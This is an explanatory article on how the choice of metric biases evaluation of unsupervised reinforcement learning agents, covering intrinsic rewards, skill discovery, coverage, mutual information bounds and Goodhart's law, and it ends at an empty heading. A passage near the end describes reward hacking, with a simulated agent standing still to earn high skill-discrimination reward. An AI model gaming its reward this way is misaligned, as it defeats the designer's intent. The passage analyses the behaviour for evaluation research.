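# How the choice of evaluation criterion biases what unsupervised reinforcement learning agents appear to learn

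## What unsupervised reinforcement learning agents learn and why they are hard to score

Unsupervised reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error without giving it a task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing a job, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In the unsupervised version, the reward comes from the agent's own experience or outputs, such as how unfamiliar a situation is or how different two of its behaviours are. Researchers use the method to prepare simulated robots and game-playing programs for tasks that nobody has yet specified, and more recently to train language models without labelled answers. Because no task defines success, anyone comparing two such agents must first choose a criterion, and that choice can determine which agent scores higher.

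### One robot, with and without a task

The half-cheetah, a standard test robot in the field, is a two-legged figure that runs in simulation. The Gym documentation's *Half Cheetah* page describes a two-dimensional body with nine links and eight joints. At each step the agent receives the *state*, s, which is 17 numbers giving the positions and speeds of the robot's parts. It then outputs the *action*, a, which is six numbers between −1 and 1 for the torques on the joints. The *policy*, π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes that rule.

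After every action the simulation returns a reward. For the half-cheetah it grows with the distance the robot moves forward, less a small cost for large torques. An episode in the current version, which the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page documents, lasts 1,000 steps. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total, which Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

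J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to rewards that come later. For this robot, a policy with a high J is one that runs fast.

*VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) treats the reward function as what defines a task, so without the forward-running reward, running is no better than lying still. Unsupervised methods instead use an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes for itself. A second phase usually follows. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the agent as first training without a task reward and then fine-tuning on one. If researchers test the agent without fine-tuning it, the test is *zero-shot*.

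The first phase alone can produce many behaviours. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated half-cheetah with no task reward, and it learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips, and fall over. Their simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line.

### Three families of intrinsic reward

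*URLB* (2021), a benchmark for unsupervised reinforcement learning agents, sorts methods into three groups by what they maximise: prediction error, the entropy of the agent's data, or the information that states carry about skills. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general survey, divides the field into two groups: rewards for learning about the environment and rewards for mastering new goals and skills. *URLB*'s division is more useful here because each group suggests a different way to score agents.

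Curiosity rewards are high where the agent's predictions fail. Alongside the policy, the agent trains a model f that predicts the next state from the present state and action, and the reward is the size of the error:

r = ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ)‖

If the model has been trained on thousands of strides and no somersaults, the agent earns more reward for a somersault than for a stride until the model learns to predict somersaults as well. A related reward, novelty, is high in states the agent has rarely visited. Both rewards have a weakness that Belikov describes. Pure noise never becomes predictable or familiar, so an agent can keep collecting reward by staying in front of a source of it.

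Other methods reward the agent for spreading its time evenly over many states. The quantity they maximise is the *entropy* of the visited states,

H(S) = −Σₛ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s. Entropy measures uncertainty, and with a base-2 logarithm the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit; a choice among ten equally likely outcomes has about 3.32. Divide the half-cheetah's track into eight equal stretches: a robot that never leaves one of them has an entropy of 0 bits over the stretches, and a robot that divides its time equally among all eight has 3. Real robot states are lists of continuous numbers that hardly ever repeat exactly, so counting visits does not work. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Curriculum for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common substitute, which estimates entropy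 from the distance between each visited state and its near neighbours among the others. Widely scattered states give a high estimate.

Skill-discovery methods train many behaviours at once. At the start of each episode the training program draws a code z at random, and the policy, now written π(a|s,z), receives it as an extra input. The behaviour that results while z stays fixed is a *skill*. A second network, the *discriminator* q(z|s), takes a visited state and estimates which skill was running. Eysenbach and colleagues used the reward

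r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that code in the first place. The reward is positive whenever the discriminator does better than it could have done by knowing the odds alone. On average it gives a lower bound on the *mutual information* between states and skills,

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

which is the drop in uncertainty about the skill once one knows the state.

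Suppose the half-cheetah has two skills, each with probability one half, and an observer records only whether the robot stands to the left or the right of its starting point. Before looking, the observer's uncertainty about which skill is running, H(Z), is 1 bit. If skill 1 always goes right and skill 2 always goes left, the side identifies the skill, so H(Z|S) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. If both skills go either way equally often, the observer learns nothing from the side and the mutual information is 0. If each skill goes to its own side 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

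With two equally likely skills, the mutual information between skill and state cannot exceed 1 bit, however far the robot runs. Moving ten centimetres to each side scores as high as moving ten metres, provided the observer can tell left from right. Eysenbach and colleagues recognised in 2018 that a slight difference between states can make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. They added a term that pushes each skill to act as randomly as possible, so that skills have to keep well apart to remain recognisable. This has not solved the problem. Belikov gives the example of an agent that starts at the centre of a disc and observes its own position. It can assign each skill a slice of the disc and make every skill identifiable while barely leaving the centre.

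Later methods therefore reward outcomes for being far apart as well as different. METRA (2024) measures distance by the time it takes to get from one state to another, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) credits it with scaling to robots that learn from images how to move. However, *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which builds on METRA, acknowledges that maximising such distances favours large movements and hinders the small, precise ones needed to handle objects.

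### Why there is no obvious score

A robot trained to run can be evaluated by its training reward, because the user wants speed and the reward measures speed. An agent trained without a task also has a training objective, such as producing prediction errors or recognisable skills, but hardly anyone wants these for their own sake. They are meant to help the agent learn behaviours that will be useful for later tasks, which are still unknown.

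Judged by the forward-running reward, a half-cheetah fails if it runs backwards or falls over. But running backwards is the skill it needs if the next task is to back away from an obstacle. Eysenbach and colleagues note that some skills learned without reward will earn little on a given task and others a lot, and that picking the best one is often enough to do well. The same agent can therefore look much worse when scored by the average over all its skills than by its best skill.

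Intrinsic rewards are not directly comparable either. Prediction error is measured in the units of the state and mutual information in bits, and there is no way to convert between them. Even two agents with the same kind of reward can't be safely compared, because each reward usually depends on a network that trained along with the agent. Lintunen points out that such rewards drift as the network's parameters change, so the same movement may earn different amounts early and late in training. A higher reward could therefore come from better skills or merely from a better discriminator.

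Researchers define "diverse" skills differently. Depending on the method, they are skills that an observer can tell apart, that are hard to transform into one another, or that lie many time steps apart. Lintunen concludes that skill diversity lacks an objective metric and proposes the Vendi Score, which counts effectively distinct skills under a similarity function. This makes the choice of similarity function explicit but leaves it to the user.

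### The measures in use

The training reward is the easiest measure to obtain. It shows whether the optimisation is working and can help compare two runs of one method, subject to the drift just described. It is of little use for comparing different methods.

For years, researchers usually presented an agent's skills by plotting their paths on a map, with one colour for each skill, and readers judged by eye whether the paths spread out and stayed apart. Yang and colleagues complained in 2024 that the field lacked quantitative metrics and relied mainly on these plots. A plot can show only two or three dimensions, and the half-cheetah's state has 17, so somebody must already know which ones matter, even though the agent is supposed to learn without such guidance.

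*State coverage* replaces visual inspection with a count. The evaluator divides chosen features of the state into a grid and counts the cells the agent visits. In a fairly typical example from 2026, Park and colleagues ran 48 episodes with randomly drawn skills and counted distinct cells one unit wide in the two horizontal directions. For a simulated fish, they used three dimensions and cells of 0.01 units. Their choice of features and cell size again depends on knowledge of the environment, an objection Yang and colleagues had raised against earlier uses of coverage.

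The remaining measure is performance on *downstream tasks*, for which the evaluator gives the agent a task reward after the unsupervised phase. In the tests by Park and colleagues, a new controller learned to choose among frozen skills to reach a goal. Such tests come closest to the purpose of the training, but they also require further learning, which may itself succeed or fail. Yang and colleagues warn that they can also be biased towards whichever tasks the evaluator happened to select.

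Coverage does not always predict task performance. Park and colleagues removed one component from their method, an encoder that discourages the policy from relying on information such as the robot's absolute position. Without it, a four-legged robot still covered a lot of ground during unsupervised training, but it struggled on a task that started it from random places. Its skills had come to depend on its position, which the coverage figure alone did not show.

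### Proxies and construct validity

Each of these measures is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property of interest. Whether it captures that property is a matter of *construct validity*, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is meant to measure. The paper traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who held that the issue arises whenever people interpret a test as a measure of an attribute that cannot be measured directly. Exploration, diversity and readiness for future tasks are all such attributes.

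Evidence of validity is often missing even in better-funded areas of the field. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Their review did not cover robot control, but its distinctions apply there too. *Content validity* concerns whether a test represents every important aspect of the property. Counting the floor cells a half-cheetah visits lacks content validity, because a flip on the spot adds almost nothing to the count. *Predictive validity* concerns whether a score forecasts later performance. Yang and colleagues compared six agents controlling a simulated ant and found correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 between their four metrics and performance on later tasks. But six agents is a small sample, and all the tasks involved reaching particular destinations,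 which favors agents that spread out over the floor. The correlations might be quite different for tasks that need a delicate grip.

In a simpler experiment from the same work, two agents explored a tree-shaped maze, one trained on a curiosity reward called ICM and the other on an entropy reward called APT. Both had the same extra term for telling skills apart. In the plots, the APT agent's paths are thick and stay near the start, while the ICM agent's are thin and reach further. Yet Yang and colleagues report higher state coverage for APT, at 1,397 against 1,215 for ICM, averaged over five runs. They measure coverage with an entropy estimate based on distances between neighbouring states, adapted from APT, rather than by counting cells. APT was therefore trained on much the same quantity that the metric measures, a case of *objective–metric overlap*. The overlap may not account for the whole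 gap, because the ICM results varied a lot between runs, and in another maze a different entropy method, SMM, scored below ICM on the same measure. But when one method outscores another, the score alone cannot show whether it learned more or was trained to produce what the score measures.

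## Checking whether the metric repeats the training objective

The overlap between APT and the coverage score in the tree maze becomes visible when one writes the two formulas next to each other. APT's reward grows with the logarithm of the distance between a visited state and its near neighbours. Yang and colleagues compute state coverage as

SC ∝ Σᵢ log ‖sᵢ − sᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾‖

where sᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest neighbour of the visited state sᵢ. Whatever pushes the agent's states further apart raises both numbers.

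Anyone evaluating an unsupervised agent or judging a published comparison can start by writing down what each method, including the baselines, maximised during training and what the metric measures. The notes should cover which parts of the state each formula uses, which distance it uses and whether it depends on a trained network. These details are often in an appendix. It also helps to find out how the researchers chose their settings, because a metric can shape an agent through those choices without appearing in its reward.

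### Degrees of overlap

In the simplest case, the metric and the objective differ only by a constant. Suppose researchers train an agent on log q(z|s) − log p(z) and then report the average of log q(z|s). If all skills are equally likely, log p(z) is constant, so the reported score is the average reward shifted by a fixed amount. Different units can hide this. Eysenbach and colleagues use natural logarithms, which makes the maximum reward for four skills 1.39 instead of 2 bits, but the ranking of agents stays the same.

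Two measures can also have different formulas and still rise together. Discriminator accuracy is a percentage and mutual information is a number of bits, but mutual information is highest when the visited states reveal the skill completely, and the best possible discriminator is then always right. Below that point the two can diverge slightly, though a method that maximises one will usually do well on the other.

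Sometimes the metric and the training objective have different formulas but use the same features of the state. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige et al., 2022) compared four methods based on mutual information with four from quality diversity, an evolutionary approach that builds a large collection of different policies. (Most of these methods also used a task reward.) One of the evolutionary methods, MAP-Elites, divides a description of behaviour, such as the robot's final position, into cells and keeps the best policy it finds for each cell. To score diversity, Chalumeau and colleagues also sorted every method's policies into a grid of 1,024 cells and applied metrics from quality-diversity research. They note that their grid may use different features from the ones a method uses internally. Where the features are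 the same, MAP-Elites trains by filling the same grid that is later used to score it. Two of the other evolutionary methods learn their own description of behaviour and should benefit less. Chalumeau and colleagues also tested adaptation to changed conditions and planning with the learned skills. Across all three kinds of test, the evolutionary methods did as well as the others and sometimes better.

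A metric may also share a trained network with the reward. During training, the discriminator learns to recognise the skills, and the policy learns to visit states where that discriminator can identify the skill. The discriminator's accuracy may therefore depend on cues that another network would miss. Training a new discriminator on fresh episodes removes this dependence, but the metric still measures the quantity that the policy learned to maximise.

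Researchers may use the metric to tune or select the method. If they try twenty settings and keep the one with the highest coverage, they have optimised coverage, even if the agent's reward is unrelated to it. To detect this, a reader has to check how the researchers chose the *hyperparameters*, the settings fixed before training, because comparing the formulas for the reward and the metric will not reveal it.

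### Three agents on a ring

A constructed example shows how much the choice of metric can matter. It has a ring of 100 cells and three agents, each with four equally likely skills. Each skill spends equal time in each cell it uses, and we ignore the steps taken to reach those cells.

| Agent | What each skill does | Mutual information I(S;Z) | Best discriminator accuracy | State coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
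| A | Stands still on its own cell | 2 bits | 100% | 4% |
| B | Roams half the ring, a quarter-turn on from the previous skill | 1 bit | 50% | 100% |
| C | Sweeps its own quarter of the ring | 2 bits | 100% | 100% |

Before looking at the ring, an observer has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about which skill is running. For agents A and C, every visited cell belongs to exactly one skill, so seeing the cell removes all the uncertainty. For agent B, every cell belongs to two skills, so one bit of uncertainty remains and even the best discriminator can only guess between the two.

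Agent A scores twice as high as agent B on mutual information, but B scores twenty-five times as high as A on coverage. If A was trained to maximise mutual information and B to maximise coverage, each method's developers could publish a table in which their own method wins.

Mutual information also gives A and C the same score, even though C visits twenty-five times as many cells. *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) gives H(Z) as the upper limit of mutual information, and A and C both reach it. Mutual information can be written as H(S) − H(S|Z), the spread of all visited states minus the spread within each skill, which is 2 − 0 for A and 6.64 − 4.64 for C. When a skill spreads over more states without entering those of another skill, both terms grow by the same amount, so the difference stays at 2 bits.

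Simulated robots have behaved like agent A. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Balancing State Exploration and Skill Diversity in Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that a large fixed reward for diversity made the robots prefer static postures, which are easy to distinguish by their final states. *COLLIE* (2026) also warns that maximising mutual information does not encourage exploration and may lead to static behaviours.

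Agent C ranks first or ties for first in every column, but it isn't the best agent for every task. If the task is to stay on one of the four cells that A uses, A can do it immediately, while all of C's skills move the agent away.

### Metrics that steer the training

Yang and colleagues recognise that one metric is not enough and propose four. Besides coverage, they use PMI, an estimate of mutual information based on distances between neighbouring states. For each skill z, they also measure I(S;1_z), the mutual information between the visited states and whether that skill is running, where 1_z equals 1 while skill z runs and 0 otherwise. MSEPIN is the median of this quantity over the skills, and LSEPIN is the minimum.

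These four metrics provide fewer than four independent checks. On the ring, I(S;1_z) is 0.81 bits for every skill of agents A and C and 0.31 bits for every skill of agent B. PMI (if estimated accurately), MSEPIN and LSEPIN would therefore all rank A equal to C and above B, and only coverage would penalize an agent that never moves.

The same work then uses the metrics to guide training. The training program selects from several intrinsic rewards, including ICM, APT and SMM, each with the usual term for telling skills apart. It trains the agent with one reward for a block of episodes, then recomputes the metrics and records how much they improved. In later rounds it more often chooses rewards that brought large improvements, while still trying those it has seldom used. The procedure uses no task reward, so it is still unsupervised, and there is nothing wrong with it as a method. But it makes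 the metrics part of the training objective, and Yang and colleagues then compare the resulting agent with its rivals on those same metrics.

The results closely match the metrics that guided the choice of reward. When only coverage guided it, the agent's coverage in the tree maze was 1,475, against 1,397 for APT alone and 1,391 for a program that chose rewards at random. When coverage, PMI and LSEPIN guided it together, coverage was 1,394, no better than APT alone, but the other scores were higher than under coverage alone: 921 against 887 for PMI, 199 against 179 for LSEPIN and 275 against 233 for MSEPIN. MSEPIN did not guide the training, but it summarises the same per-skill values as LSEPIN. In a different maze, the agent guided by several metrics scored highest on all four, with a coverage of 1,553 against 1,457 for APT, the next best.

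The simulated ant test gives better evidence because the agents there also had to reach set destinations, and neither the rewards nor the program used the task score. A task score closer to zero is better.

| Agent | Task score | Coverage | LSEPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DADS, original version | −0.340 | 2,501 | 29.9 |
| Guided choice of reward | −0.467 | 2,271 | 26.7 |
| SMM | −0.680 | 2,417 | 18.2 |
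| APT | −0.991 | 1,082 | 2.6 |
| Random choice of reward | −0.999 | 308 | about 0 |
| ICM | −1.001 | 627 | about 0 |

The guided agent did better than any of the rewards it was built from and better than random switching between them, which supports the claim that the guidance helped. DADS, an earlier skill-discovery method, did better still, though its original version relies on special tuning and prior knowledge of which state dimensions matter.

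The table gives less support to coverage as a metric, since coverage would have ranked SMM above the guided agent. Yang and colleagues report high correlations, but much of the correlation comes from the gap between three agents that made some headway on the task and three that scored about −1. Among the three weakest, coverage varies more than threefold while the task score hardly changes. LSEPIN does rank the top four agents correctly.

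### A score taken from the reward

Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal-D and were unusually open about how their main score relates to the training reward. They divide the robot's state into parts, such as position and rate of turning, and give each part its own intrinsic reward from either METRA or DIAYN, the method of Eysenbach and colleagues. The METRA reward is

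r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ z

where s′ is the next state and φ is an encoder, a network that turns a state into a short list of numbers. The reward is high when the encoded state moves in the direction that the code z specifies. For these parts of the state, the evaluation score is the cosine similarity between φ(s′) − φ(s) and z, which is the same product divided by the lengths of both vectors. The score therefore ignores how large the step was. Otherwise it repeats the reward, learned encoder included.

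For the parts of the state trained with DIAYN, the score is the cosine similarity between the code and the discriminator's average guess. Cathomen and colleagues warn that scores for different types of reward are not comparable, and that one should compare only the same part of the state across runs. Comparing across reward types could mislead because the scores have different baselines. With METRA, movement unrelated to the code should score about 0 on average. The DIAYN codes are lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so if a code has four numbers, a discriminator that has learned nothing and always guesses four equal shares still scores at least 0.5.

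The score is informative when used as recommended. One experiment compared training with and without a "style" reward, which encourages a stable posture. Adding the reward raised the position score from 0.27 to 0.68 and cut the share of steps with forbidden thigh contacts from 4.04% to 0.03%. The style reward includes a penalty for contacts of the thighs, shanks and base, so the drop in contacts shows that the penalty worked and is not an independent check on safety. The higher position score is arguably more interesting, because the style reward has no term for the robot's horizontal position.

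Cathomen and colleagues compared methods using a separate diversity measure. They drew more than 10,000 skills, averaged the states each one visited, and took the standard deviation of those averages. Their combination, METRA for position and DIAYN for turning, scored 8.78 for position, behind plain METRA at 9.83. For turning it scored 1.03, behind a version that used DIAYN for each part separately, at 1.81. It ranked third of five for both position and turning, so it was a compromise between the two rewards, although Cathomen and colleagues present the results as showing that the combination outperforms a single algorithm.

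The evidence for the combination comes from a navigation task in which the robot had to reach points up to 15 metres away and face a given direction. The combination reached the goal in about 80% of episodes, against 30% for plain METRA, 4% for DIAYN on each part and 87% for a controller with a hand-designed lower level. The results varied widely between runs, and the task requires exactly the two abilities, moving and turning, that the researchers had rewarded separately. Even so, someone choosing by either diversity column alone would not have picked the agent that did best on the task.

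### Nearest neighbours in the reward and the metric

ComSD, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, uses distances between neighbours in both its reward and its metrics. The reward encourages exploration by pushing visited states apart, and diversity by making states match the code of the skill that produced them. Liu and colleagues assess the skills with AKD, which estimates how much ground one skill covers, and MS-coverage, which estimates how different the skills are from each other.

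| Quantity | What it averages | Points it compares | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration reward | Log distance to nearest neighbours | Pairs of successive states from a training batch | Learned encoding |
| AKD | Distance to nearest neighbours | 1,000 states from one skill | State of the robot |
| MS-coverage | Distance to nearest neighbours | Average states of eleven skills | State of the robot |

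AKD is similar to the exploration reward. MS-coverage is less similar, because it compares whole skills by their averages, and the results suggest that this difference matters. CIC, whose reward also uses neighbour distances, was among the highest on maximum AKD across skills but among the lowest on MS-coverage. A neighbour-distance reward does not guarantee a high AKD either. Liu and colleagues report AKDs of 8 to 10 for CIC's skills but only 0 to 2 for those of APS, which also has such a reward. ComSD's lead on MS-coverage therefore does not just reflect its exploration reward.

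The range of AKD across skills overlaps more strongly with the training objective. ComSD varies the weight of the diversity reward according to the first number in each code, so that some skills are rewarded more for exploring and others for being recognisable. Liu and colleagues report an AKD range of 0 to 10 as evidence that ComSD finds behaviours at many levels of activity. Because the weighting was meant to produce this variation, the range confirms that the mechanism works, but it is weaker evidence that ComSD has learned more than a method not designed to produce it.

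MS-coverage and the diversity measure of Cathomen and colleagues share a further weakness, which is that both replace each skill with its average state. Suppose the ring is a circle of radius 1 and agent A's four cells are evenly spaced. A skill's average position is then 1 from the centre for agent A, 0.90 for agent C and 0.64 for agent B. Any measure of how far apart these averages lie will give the highest score to agent A, which stands still.

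Liu and colleagues also ran tests outside these metrics. When a new controller had to choose among frozen skills, ComSD beat all six rival methods on 15 of 16 tasks. When a single skill was adjusted to each task, ComSD matched or beat CIC on 11 of 16. However, they chose the settings of ComSD's weighting based on downstream task performance, and the weight ranges from 0.001 for one robot to 1.25 for another. The rival methods kept their published settings, so some of ComSD's advantage may come from tuning, although a lead on 15 tasks is hard to explain by tuning alone.

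### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and criterion contamination

Objective–metric overlap is easily confused with *Goodhart's law*. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, a remark quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes this precise. Even if a measure M correlates well with a goal G across all options, the correlation may be close to zero or even negative among the options in the top 1% on M.

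Some loss is to be expected whenever a measure contains error. If the score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed and equally variable, an agent that scores ten points above average will on average be only five points above average in quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a worse case, in which optimising the measure too hard does harm when the gap between measure and goal is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme gaps are not especially rare.

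Goodhart's law describes how the link between a proxy and a goal can weaken when the proxy is optimized. Overlap is a relation between a metric and a training objective, and researchers can find it before training any agents. Overlap may be harmless: if a robot's job is to inspect every room of a building, training it for coverage and scoring it by coverage is sensible. Goodhart's law can also apply when no training reward overlaps with the metric, for instance if researchers try hundreds of methods and publish the few that do best on a benchmark. Agent A has both problems. Training pushed it to an extreme where distinct skills no longer imply useful variety, and a metric that repeats the objective cannot reveal this.

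*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward while defeating the designer's purpose. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) refers to optimisation that subverts the designer's intent, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial Goodhart" for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy. If the designer wanted movement, agent A's standing still is a simple case of reward hacking. A metric can lack independence even when there is no reward hacking. Agent C does what the designer hoped for, but scoring it by mutual information still repeats its training objective.

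Psychologists who study job performance face a related problem when they judge a test against a "criterion", such as a supervisor's rating of employees. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), *criterion contamination* occurs when the measure includes things that are not part of the job or responds to irrelevant factors, and *criterion deficiency* occurs when it leaves out important aspects of the job. If a supervisor has seen the employees' entrance-test scores before rating them, the ratings are contaminated, and the test will seem to predict performance better than it does.

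Overlap resembles this example because in both cases the thing being evaluated has influenced the standard. But the content that a metric shares with an objective may be fully relevant. On the ring, mutual information is deficient because it leaves out movement. Because of the overlap, this omission benefits the method that maximises mutual information, whose objective does the least to encourage movement. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) lists another bias, unequal scale units. This applies to the METRA and DIAYN scores, since 0.5 can mean real learning on one scale and none on the other.

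### When overlap is defensible

A method's own objective is worth reporting because readers should know whether the method learns recognisable skills if its developers claim that it does. A low score is especially informative. If an agent with four skills reaches only 0.3 of a possible 2 bits, it has not learned what it was trained to learn, and no downstream test is needed to show this.

To support a claim of success, developers should report an untrained agent's score and the maximum possible score, so that readers can see how much training added. If the metric uses a learned discriminator, they should train a new one on new episodes. They should also limit the claim to what the method shows, since showing that training raised a quantity doesn't show that the quantity matters. For example, Cathomen and colleagues found that training on mirrored copies of the robot's experience often lowered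 the METRA scores, yet they judged the resulting skills better structured and easier to interpret, with the robot turning equally well in both directions.

The more ambitious defence is that the metric and the objective overlap because both track something useful. Recognisable skills give a controller distinct options, and an agent that has visited more places may find a later goal sooner. Yang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, maximising I(S;Z) prepares an agent optimally for certain downstream tasks. An evaluator who relies on this result has to check that the assumptions hold and that the evaluation tasks are among those it covers.

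This defence requires evidence from outside the metric, such as performance on tasks that played no part in training or tuning. The metric should also correlate with task performance among agents that have all learned something, not only distinguish agents that work from those that fail. The evidence is stronger if agents that score well on the metric without training on it also do well on the tasks. Researchers can also train harder on the objective and see whether task performance keeps rising with the metric. If task performance levels off or falls while the metric climbs, the metric is no longer useful beyond that point.

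It also matters which method the overlap favours. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning* (2021) compared its method, IBOL, with versions of DIAYN, VALOR and DADS. The metrics were the mutual information between the code and the robot's final location, and two related measures of how separate the skills are. DIAYN and DADS both maximise forms of mutual information, so these metrics should suit them reasonably well, but IBOL still led on all three with four robots. That is more persuasive than a win on a quantity that only IBOL maximised. However, the metrics counted only the coordinates that describe movement from place to place, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of skill.

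## Measuring how well skills can be told apart

The metrics on which IBOL beat DIAYN and DADS are based on mutual information. Researchers cannot compute mutual information exactly for a robot with continuous states, so they estimate it, usually with a discriminator, a network that recognises the skills. A better discriminator gives a higher estimate for the same skills, so the score partly reflects the discriminator's quality.

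### The bound behind Variational Intrinsic Control and DIAYN

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), a skill-discovery method from 2016, and DIAYN both train on the same approximation, whose derivation Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, set out. Writing the entropies as averages gives

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = E[log p(z|s)] − E[log p(z)]

where E is the average over the skills and states that occur when the agent runs, and p(z|s) is the true probability that skill z is running when the agent is in state s. Calculating p(z|s) would require knowing exactly how often each skill visits each state, so both methods use the discriminator's estimate q(z|s) instead. The error this introduces is

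E[log p(z|s)] − E[log q(z|s)] = E[KL(p(z|s) ‖ q(z|s))]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so the replacement can only lower the result:

I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s)] − E[log p(z)]

The right-hand side is the average DIAYN reward. Fitting the discriminator to recorded pairs of states and skills narrows the gap between the two sides, while training the policy makes the skills easier to recognise. The original VIC uses only the last state of each episode and can also learn the probability p(z) of picking each skill, whereas DIAYN uses every state and keeps p(z) fixed.

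If each of the half-cheetah's two skills goes to its own side 90% of the time, the mutual information between skill and side is 0.53 bits. Three discriminators could all name the more likely skill for each side but assign it different probabilities.

| Probability given to the likelier skill | Accuracy | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 0.36 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 90% | 0.32 bits |

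The skills are the same in every row. Accuracy depends only on which skill the discriminator ranks first, whereas the bound also drops if the discriminator's probabilities are too even or too extreme. A gap of 0.2 bits between two published methods could therefore come entirely from their discriminators.

Both scores include the q(z|s) term, so a method trained on the bound has an advantage on both. Lintunen lists the original VIC and DIAYN papers among those that score an agent on the diversity reward it was trained on.

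As Lintunen explains, the "effective number of skills" in the DIAYN paper is the exponential of the entropy of p(z), the distribution from which the agent picks its skills. It therefore measures how evenly the agent picks its skills, not how well they can be told apart. If the agent picks eight skills equally often, the number is 8. If it picks one skill half the time, another a quarter of the time and two more an eighth of the time each, the entropy is 1.75 bits and the number is 2^1.75, or about 3.4. This is informative for a method like VIC that learns p(z), because the agent may end up using only a few of its skills. When p(z) is fixed and uniform, the result is the number of skills the researchers chose, even if all of them behave identically. Raising 2 to the power of the mutual information would give a count that does depend on behaviour. For the half-cheetah above, it is 1.4 skills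 out of 2.

### Why the reward favours familiar states

Campos and colleagues asked how much this reward pays for a state that the agent has never visited. Their analysis assumes N equally likely skills and a perfect discriminator, so the reward is

r = log p(z|s) + log N

In a state that only the current skill visits, p(z|s) is 1 and the reward is log N, which is 3.32 bits for ten skills. In a state that two skills visit equally often, the reward is 2.32 bits. In a state visited almost only by another skill, it is negative. In a state that no skill has visited, p(z|s) is undefined. Campos and colleagues assume that all skills are equally likely there, which makes the reward log(1/N) + log N, or 0. An agent that has found a few states where its skills can be told apart therefore loses reward when it leaves them to explore. The same holds for methods such as DADS that start from H(S) − H(S|Z).

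A trained discriminator behaves somewhat differently. When Campos and colleagues plotted one, it had divided the whole maze among the skills, including places the agent had never reached, so unvisited places could give as much reward as visited ones. But a skill already received the maximum reward just inside its own region. In practice, the agent may therefore fail to explore because going further brings no extra reward, even where the reward does not fall.

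Campos and colleagues compared their method, EDL, with two baselines, variants of VIC and DADS, in two-dimensional mazes where the agent observed its position but not the walls. Each agent learned ten skills in episodes of 50 steps. In a maze of rooms joined by narrow openings, most of the baselines' skills stayed in the first room. They went no further than a policy with random weights, and training had only sorted the random policy's movements into recognisable groups. In a corridor, moving the starting point from the centre to the left produced completely different skills.

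EDL maximises the same mutual information as the baselines but separates exploration from skill learning. It collects states from across the maze, assigns a code to each region, and then trains the policy to reach each code's region. In a simple square maze, its skills spread over the whole space, while the baselines never reached the right-hand side. This supports the claim that the baselines failed because of how they optimised the shared objective.

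The result for the maze of rooms is weaker evidence. EDL's exploration method, SMM, could not explore that maze, so Campos and colleagues gave EDL, but not the baselines, states sampled from the whole maze. They also show the skills only as plotted paths, without coverage scores.

The objective cannot exceed H(Z), even with a better optimiser. *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* attributes static skills mainly to having few codes relative to the number of states. Adding codes raises the limit, but if there are more codes than states, some skills must share a state and become indistinguishable.

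Two methods from 2021 address different parts of this problem. Relative Variational Intrinsic Control aims to avoid skills that are distinguishable but useless. It rewards skills that can be recognised by how they change the agent's relation to its surroundings. These skills were more useful to a higher-level controller than those of earlier methods. DISDAIN is for agents that learn too few skills. It trains several discriminators and gives the agent a bonus in states where they disagree, since disagreement suggests that they were trained on little data from those states. Agents learned more skills with the bonus, both in a grid of four rooms and on Atari games.

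### How the discriminator biases the score

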